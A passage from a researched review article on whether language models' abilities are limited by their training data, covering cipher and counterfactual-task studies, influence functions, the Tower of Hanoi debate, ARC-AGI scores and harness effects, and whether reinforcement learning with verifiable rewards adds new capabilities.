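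GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was. With the same cipher, it decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. This bias towards plausible text probably explains the apocalypse.

### Models that write out their reasoning

The same group repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks they compared. GPT-4 correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time. For o1-preview, the figures were 100% and 99.9%.

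Differences are hard to see when scores are that close to perfect, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the encoded message was an unlikely string of words, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. In the cipher and acronym tasks, but not the other three, it also used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one. The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect. The model's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

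Rarity was therefore no longer a near-total barrier, but it still made the model reason more and make more mistakes on hard cases. We can't tell how the model improved. It may have learned to count along the alphabet one step at a time, or OpenAI may have trained it on puzzles like these.

The model is now two years old, and there is little newer evidence on exactly these tasks. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) still uses GPT-4's cipher scores to illustrate the effect. *CoLoTa* (2025) extends the question from memory for facts to commonsense reasoning about little-known people and things. The closest work with current models is on esoteric programming languages, where the gap between common and rare languages also nearly closed once a model could run code and revise its work.

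### Tracing an answer to its documents

Counting words shows that frequency matters but not what a model takes from the text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to find which training documents lay behind particular answers. The exact way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Since nobody can retrain a large model millions of times, they estimated the result with an influence function:

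influence = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*

The term ∇*f* describes how the log-probability of the answer changes as each weight changes, and ∇*L* does the same for the model's loss on the document. *H* is the curvature of the total training loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Suppose a model has a single weight, and raising it by one unit adds 3 to the log-probability of the answer and lowers the loss on the document by 0.4. If the curvature is 2, the influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6, so the document made the answer more likely. If the curvature were 20, the influence would be only 0.06.

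Researchers can only approximate *H* for a model with billions of weights, and Ruis and colleagues ignored the attention layers. They did check the method on a smaller scale, by removing the most influential documents from a set used for further training and then retraining the model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

The researchers then ranked 5 million pieces of training text, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on answers from two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of the line between two points. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential texts 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared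 there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger.

The most influential texts for the slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope. The line through (2, 3) and (6, 11), for example, has slope (11 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 2, and a page of JavaScript that implements this formula can help with any pair of points. For the larger model, the top 100 texts for each of the 20 slope questions included at least one that gave the method in code or mathematics. A text that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the answers to most factual questions depended on different texts.

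The main weakness is that 2.5 billion tokens are a small sample of the training data. Texts with the exact answers might lie outside the sample and matter more than any text in it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the sample did contain the results of individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but the texts containing them ranked below the top 500.

They had also chosen kinds of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time. The results therefore show how models succeed at skills they have mastered, but not what happens when they fail. They are compatible with the frequency studies because a model can take a method from many documents and still apply it less reliably to unfamiliar material. The slope questions only required putting new numbers into a formula that appears explicitly in the data, so they can't show that a model combines methods in new ways.

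### Making the test common

If models score higher on what is common in their training text, a developer can raise a score by adding data that resemble the test. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmark Shadows* that this happens and that the gains don't extend to other tasks. The idea is plausible, and close to Chollet's point that developers can increase a system's skill by adding data, but their experiments support it only weakly.

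The researchers trained four models with 0.6 billion weights on about 1.2 trillion tokens each. Two had varied data throughout and differed only in learning rate. For the first half of training, a third model saw a tenth of the usual examples ten times each, and a fourth saw text that another model had rewritten in simpler, more common words. None of this material came from a benchmark or imitated one. The paper reports no test scores for the four models. It reports statistics of their weights, such as the share of weight matrices within a range the researchers consider healthy. At the end of training, this share was 78.6% for the standard model, 81.3% for the one with repeated data and 77.2% for the one with simplified text. Changing only the learning rate lowered the share to 61.2%, a far larger effect than either change to the data had.

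Zou and colleagues also compared released models that handle both text and images. AndesVL scored 96 on a test of reading documents, slightly above Qwen3-VL's 95.3, but on a test of visual mathematics it scored 27.1 and Qwen3-VL scored 51.6. Training data that favoured documents could produce this pattern, but so could many other differences between the two models, and the researchers call the comparison correlational.

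### What the counts leave open

Things may be common in training text because they are easy. People write about round numbers and simple ciphers partly for that reason, so accuracy would correlate with frequency even if models learned perfectly general rules. Kandpal's retraining and McCoy's matched tasks largely rule out ease as the explanation for facts and for simple manipulations of text. Nobody has run an equally well-controlled test of harder skills.

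Outsiders also can't count what is in a closed training set. McCoy and colleagues used C4 in place of GPT-4's data, and suggest that differences between the two may be why GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, which is more common in C4. A substitute works well for quiz facts, since Kandpal found that five public collections ranked the questions by frequency in nearly the same order. It works much less well for recent models, whose developers add private exercises and reinforcement learning after pretraining. It is also unclear what to count, because a shift of 2 is rare as a named cipher but instructions for moving along a list are very common.

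The near-copies reading of "bounded by the data" fails as a general account, because GPT-4 decoded sentences it had probably never seen in cipher, and Cohere's models solved slope problems without relying on texts that contained the answers. The familiar-combinations reading fits GPT-4's failure on a shift of 2 well, but GPT-4's partial success with an invented version of Pig Latin counts against a strict limit. The evidence supports a weaker version, in which models do worse on combinations that are rare in their data, but less so when they can work in steps.

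These tests don't rule out the new-combinations reading, mainly because none of them required a skill that was missing from the data. They don't rule out the human ceiling either. People can do all of these tasks, most of them easily, so even a perfect score would not have put a model above human level.

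## Tests built from altered and new tasks

Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data can still write questions that the data is unlikely to help answer. They can alter a familiar task so that the remembered answer is wrong, or invent tasks that resemble nothing on the web.

### Addition in base nine

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 kinds of task that models could already do to some extent and changed one assumption in each. As with the common and rare ciphers, a model with a general procedure should do about equally well on the original and altered versions.

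The simplest example is adding two-digit numbers in other bases. In base ten, 27 + 65 is 92. Base nine has no digit 9, so we carry when a column reaches nine. In the right column, 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the left column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1, and the answer is 103. The procedure is the same as in base ten, except that we carry at nine instead of ten. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right.

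| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Told to think step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| The same, with 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

To check whether GPT-4 failed because it misinterpreted "base nine", Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes after a given one in that base, and it was right 90% of the time. GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, and hardly anyone uses the other two, so this looks like the same frequency effect GPT-4 showed with shift ciphers.

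Other changes lowered accuracy more. GPT-4 could work out the result of a short Python program 73.5% of the time, but only 24.8% of the time when told that lists start at position 1 instead of 0. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy at judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%. It correctly identified where the pieces stood in every case. Its accuracy at logical deduction fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

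In the bottom row of the table, GPT-4 was shown sixteen worked sums. These can't contain the answers to a thousand others, so it must have had most of a general method for addition and needed to be shown how to apply it in an unfamiliar base. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in a model. They expect that people would manage the altered tasks given enough time, but they didn't test any people.

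### School problems with a detail changed

GSM8K is a popular set of school arithmetic word problems. Models may have seen the questions in training, so in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on bills above a certain amount, and versions with an irrelevant remark. They tested 25 models, four of which appear below. The first two are small open models.

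| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers had a small effect on scores, and almost none on GPT-4o's. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in 2025 that the drops were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the assumptions behind this argument but agree that the conclusion follows from them. Adding conditions lowered the small models' scores a lot, but extra conditions make a problem harder for anyone, so these drops are weak evidence of memorisation.

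The errors that irrelevant remarks cause are harder to explain away. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, a shopper pays today's prices, and the question adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The stronger o1-preview wrongly took 10% off. Most models' scores didn't recover even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the remark.

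Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model trained on such problems could easily learn to use every number it finds. But people also assume that a speaker mentions something for a reason. One of the questions asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think that the donation was meant to count, though the inflation mistake is clearly an error. Mirzadeh and colleagues give no scores for people on these questions, so we can't tell how much of the drop is peculiar to models.

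There don't seem to be published results for 2026 models on either of these tests. The closest newer work, *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), uses different questions. It distinguishes predicting what a program will do with a new input from working out what it would have done in a past run with a different input. For example, suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and doubles the result, and an input of 3 gave 16. To find what an input of 5 would have given, we first have to infer that the hidden number was 5, then calculate 20. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost perfect at the simple predictions but scored less than half on the questions about past runs.

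*The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four other recent models were far from perfect at tracing the long-term consequences of a changed premise. They did better on questions about science or technology. The questions are open-ended, though, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement about what a complete answer should include.

### Towers and river crossings

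Apple researchers reached a much more pessimistic conclusion using puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four such puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255.

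Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time and the eight-disk puzzle almost never. The other models' accuracy also fell to near zero at some puzzle size, and they wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size. Putting the full solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain complexity.

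*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, objected that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens a move, they would run out of the 64,000 tokens allowed at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen admits that the models failed well before that, but argues that they chose to stop, and cites one model's statement that it would leave out the rest to avoid a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues answer that in the eight-disk puzzle the first illegal move typically came around move 40. A model that had only cut its answer short would have made no illegal moves.

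Small random slips don't fully explain the collapse either. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will solve a 31-move puzzle in 97% of attempts and a 255-move puzzle in 77%. The actual drop in success was much steeper, so the chance of a slip on each move must have grown with the length of the puzzle.

Lawsen's second objection was that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the models were still given a zero on those cases. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped them, and point out that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though three pairs need only 11 crossings. They suggest that examples of the larger puzzles are scarce on the web. But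 the three-pair version is a classic, usually told about jealous husbands and their wives, so scarcity alone is a poor explanation. Lawsen offers a better one, which is that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is nearly automatic, whereas a river crossing requires the solver to choose among several possibilities and look ahead.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk tower instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out programs because standard solutions are probably in the training data, and a model can indeed write this one from memory. But listing 255 moves without error isn't much of a test of generalisation either, since a model can understand the method and still make a mistake along the way. To test whether a model can solve an unfamiliar problem, we need one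 whose solution isn't already well known.

### Puzzles without instructions

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose and published the first set in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

Suppose the first grid has a blue block of three squares on the left and a blue block of five on the right. In the paired grid, the block of five has turned red. The rule might be "colour the block on the right" or "colour the largest block". The next pair has blocks of six, two and four squares from left to right, and the block of six turns red, which rules out the first rule. The solver then receives a grid with blocks of three, seven and four, and has to colour the block of seven. The solver only needs to see objects, count and compare, but has to find the rule from two examples.

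Until late 2024, language models did badly on this first set, now called ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o solved about 5%. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, whose training included the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new puzzles have the same format but often combine several rules. Leading reasoning models at first scored below 10%. The best entry in that year's prize competition, which limits computing power, reached 24%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026.

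ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this as a change from passive tests to tests of adapting on the fly. A player sees a grid and a few possible actions, but isn't told what the actions do or how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, not just on how many games it wins.

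Early scores were low, with GPT-5.5 at 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how the testers connected it to the games.

### Two scores for one model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It controls what the model sees at each turn, including how much of its own earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the unpublished Semi-Private games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and summarises long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost.

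| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, its oldest messages too. The model then had to work out the game afresh at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.)

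These settings contain no information about the games, and a person who forgot their reasons after every move would also play badly, so the higher score seems a fair measure of what Astra can do. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

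It's less clear which feature of the adapter matters most. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning turned off, which should have left little private reasoning to keep. That suggests much of the benefit came from a good record of earlier moves. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that its own harness raised the score of the weaker Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%, but nobody appears to have confirmed this independently.

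Astra also learned the games with little trial and error. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them, and the human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. A program that won by trying everything would have needed many more actions than people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could win.

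Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game. In one, "extend8 to3" recorded a planned change to one of the coloured mechanisms. In a separate experiment where it could run code, Astra wrote programs for a maze game with guards. The first found routes, later ones handled combat and predicted the guards' patrols, and another checked the predictions against what happened.

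### A test based on compression

In a Nautilus interview, *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London argues that ARC measures the wrong thing because it rewards a system for behaving like a person. His team's test, published in *Nature Communications*, measures abstraction and prediction instead. It uses short sequences and inverse problems, in which the solver sees some data and has to find a process that could have produced them.

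This test is based on compression, which Zenil regards as the essence of science. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 has a short description, the squares of the whole numbers, and anyone who finds it can predict the next term. Zenil defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible. A computer can approach this standard but never fully meet it, as with Lattimore and Hutter's search for the simplest rule.

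Zenil's team found that some newer models did worse than their predecessors, which he takes as evidence that companies optimise their models for tests based on human abilities. If so, rising ARC scores would be weaker evidence about learning in general. But a model can get worse at continuing short sequences for other reasons, such as training that favours conversation, and a drop on one test doesn't show what caused a gain on another. Still, Zenil told Nautilus that the people who expect intelligence to come from pattern matching and more data are "more right than I believed". He attributes the recent mathematical proofs to systems that combine language models with symbolic tools.

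### Learning ability or more practice

Scores rose on all three ARC tests, faster each time. They stayed low for five years on the first, about one year on the second and six months on the third. This could mean that models became better at learning new things, or that developers became quicker at producing practice material. A company that sees 25 public games can generate thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. In Chollet's terms, a hidden game would then be new to the model but in a format the developers already knew.

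There is direct evidence that some models saw material about the grid puzzles in training. The model o3 was trained on the public set, and the ARC Prize 2025 report describes evidence from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models are given the puzzles as digits, and the prompt never says which colour each digit stands for. Gemini still used the right colours, so it had probably seen ARC puzzles, or discussions of them, in training. This doesn't mean that it had seen the hidden puzzles or their solutions.

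There is no comparable evidence about Astra and the games, though outsiders can't rule out practice on similar ones. OpenAI says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, and its launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praising the model's ability to solve novel environments and "how efficiently it learns to do so". In the July post, OpenAI also argued that earlier models' poor results were largely due to the harness. As further evidence of adaptability, it cited GPT-5.6 Sol's success at a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and guides to the original had been online for years.

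ARC Prize takes a middle position in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication. It calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format. Each game has a fixed goal and always responds to the same action in the same way, while real problems often have no fixed goal and respond less consistently.

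The best way to separate the two explanations would be a test in a new format, with no public examples, given to models that were finished before the test was announced. The harness would need to preserve the models' memory between turns, because otherwise a low score might only reflect the loss of that memory, as it partly did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The organisers could use such a test only once, because the questions would pass through the developers' computers.

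ARC Prize could also run models from before March 2026 on the existing games, in an adapter that kept their reasoning. High scores would suggest that these models could already learn such games without special practice. Researchers could also alter the games in steps, as Wu and colleagues altered arithmetic, and see whether scores fall gradually or collapse. The cleanest experiment, which only a developer could run, is to train two copies of a model, one with ARC-like games and one without, and compare them on ARC-AGI-3 and on an unrelated kind of unfamiliar task. If practice raised only the ARC-AGI-3 score, that would suggest it had prepared the model for the test but not for unfamiliar tasks in general.

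Training on more tasks might well raise both a model's test scores and its general ability to learn. Small networks learned general rules when their training tasks varied enough, and Lake and Baroni's network learned to interpret new words by practising on a stream of invented languages. A model that has practised on thousands of different games may likewise have become better at working out games, so more training tasks and better general learning ability can both explain a higher score. The important question is how far the ability extends beyond the kinds of task in the practice set.

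Even a high score in an entirely new format wouldn't test whether a model can come up with an idea that its training data lacked. ARC's designers build the games from elementary ideas, such as objects and counting, that they expect every player to have, so a model can win by combining familiar ideas in a new way. If the games really are unlike its training data, a win is evidence against the view that models can only use familiar combinations.

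## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed it got much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers disagree about what this training does. It may only make a model more likely to write solutions it could already find occasionally, in which case the pretraining data still set the limit. Or it may build skills the base model lacked, in which case the limit rises as training continues.

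### The training loop

Developers start with a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
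3. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage. This is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and one succeeds. The average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failed one has an advantage of about −0.26. The one success therefore has a strong effect on the weights. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns from failed attempts at a problem only when at least one other attempt succeeds.

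### What pass@k measures

To find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is one in a million, 256 attempts give a pass@k of about 0.03%. With 768 attempts at such a problem in each round of training, the first success to learn from would take about 1,300 rounds on average.

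Suppose a task needs two skills, and the model manages each 10% of the time, independently of the other. Then *p* is 1%, and pass@k for 256 attempts is about 92%. Even a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success, so training can start to make the combination more common.

This can also bring harder tasks within reach. A task that needs four such skills has a *p* of 0.01% at first, so only 0.2% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If training on easier tasks raises each skill from 10% to 50%, *p* rises to about 6% and the share of groups with a success rises to 64%. The model can then learn from a task that was practically useless for training before. This calculation assumes that the skills improve beyond the problems in the training set.

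Researchers usually report the average pass@k over a set of problems, which can rise for small *k* while falling for large *k*. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. With a single attempt, the average rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one, so the average falls from about 100% to 50%.

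### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, testing them on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the base models caught up and usually passed them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

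The researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves and tested it at several stages on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and on an easier set called MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
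| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The success rate with one attempt more than doubled on both sets, while the rate with 256 attempts changed little at first and then fell. The base model's advantage with many attempts is less general than the paper's summary suggests. All six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared gave slightly better results than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts.

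They also checked which problems the models solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a sample of programming problems, a starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning, because it assigns a high probability to the trained model's solutions. They tested this on only two problems, and their measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens in a solution. If the base model gave one crucial step in a 1,000-token solution a one-in-a-million chance, that step would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4%. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model finds most of a solution's tokens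 likely, but it may still be unlikely to produce the whole solution.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did expand what a small model could solve. A model with 7 billion weights that learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. This shows that a small model can learn new methods from a larger one. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether its methods came from that training or were already in its own base model.

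Systems such as AlphaZero start from random play and still surpass people at board games, apparently without any such limit. Yue and colleagues suggest that language is harder to explore because there are far more possible outputs. A language model needs pretraining to write anything worth rewarding, but pretraining also steers its attempts towards what it already knows. The researchers suggest that better exploration methods, more training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit.

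### Questions gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, studied which questions a model gains and loses the ability to answer through training. Its subtitle was originally *Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin*, where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the revised version has *May or May Not*. The change matters because the simplest argument for a limit is weak. It holds that training can't take a model outside the base model's support, but a language model gives every token some probability, however small, so every finite text is within its support. It is more useful to ask whether the base model finds a right answer within a realistic number of attempts.

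Wu and colleagues mostly allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt passed. One of their main test cases was ProRL, a method by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) for keeping reinforcement learning productive over long runs. It penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, but periodically replaces the reference with a newer version so that the model can keep changing. Liu's team had reported that ProRL extended a small model's abilities on puzzles where the starting model did poorly. Four people worked on both ProRL and *The Invisible Leash*.

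| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion weights) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1 (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Chance alone produces some gains and losses. If a model solves a question once in *n* attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a run of *n* attempts. If the same model were run twice, such a question would appear as gained 23% of the time and lost 23% of the time. Chance could explain Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses, but it can't explain why ProRL lost over three times as many questions as it gained.

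ProRL's training extended what the model could do on a few tasks and reduced it on more. On a hard graph-colouring task, where neighbouring points must have different colours, ProRL's success rate with one attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts the researchers tried.

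The losses don't follow from the idea of rewarding right answers. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the training in which each question has its own set of probabilities. If the base model's success rate is *p*, the new rate is

*p*′ = *mp* / (1 − *p* + *mp*)

where *m* is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly the training favours right answers. With *p* = 10% and *m* = 9, the new rate is 50%. It is never lower than the old one, so pass@k can't fall for any *k*. In a real model all questions share the same weights, and the training program sees only a limited number of attempts. Learning to do better on one question can therefore make the model worse at another.

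A comparison with supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, supports the view that the losses are avoidable. With the same starting model and dataset, supervised training maintained or increased the share of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six mathematics tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the supervised one with one attempt (41% versus 36%) but fewer with 256 attempts (55% versus 67%).

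### Ability or luck

With thousands of attempts, a model can get a right answer without knowing how to solve the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a more than 99.9% chance in 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that ProRL's starting model got 93.3% of the 2024 AIME problems right at least once in 8,192 attempts each, while the first version of ProRL got 83.3%. These scores are weak evidence of ability unless someone also checks the reasoning.

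Guessing probably favours the base model, because its answers vary more and so are more likely to include the right one by luck. Across five mathematics tests, the starting model's final answers varied as much as if it had chosen evenly among about 3.7 answers per question, and ProRL reduced this to about 1.9.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind right answers to questions that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model solved 25 such questions and reasoned validly at least once on 24 of them. On the AIME, after removing problems that a model could easily guess, they found valid reasoning for five of the six clear cases. So most of the hard problems the base model solved, at the numbers of attempts they used, were not just lucky guesses, although the AIME sample is tiny.

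Even a hand check leaves some doubtful cases. Yue and colleagues print as correct one of the base model's solutions to a question about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model finds the right equation but writes 1,924 where the sum is 2,024, and 805 where it should have 905. The two mistakes cancel, giving the right answer, 73. The method was sound, so this was more than a guess, but a strict marker wouldn't accept the calculation.

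Programming problems are a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests by accident. Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern there, so guessing can't fully explain why base models catch up.

But a model that needs thousands of attempts to match another is still less capable. On one set of dice problems with fractions as answers, ProRL's starting model solved none within four attempts, 54% within 2,048 and all within 8,192. ProRL solved them all within 32. Judged by reliability, ProRL gained a capability here, as it did in graph colouring, whether or not the starting model could eventually produce the right answers. The large-*k* results help answer only the narrower question of whether training found solutions that were practically absent before.

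### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They invented functions that change strings of letters and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. The model first learned each function separately, with its definition in the prompt. The researchers then hid the definitions and asked for the results of nested functions. For example, if func_16 reverses a string and func_2 repeats it a given number of times, func_2(func_16("cat"), 3) is "tactactac".

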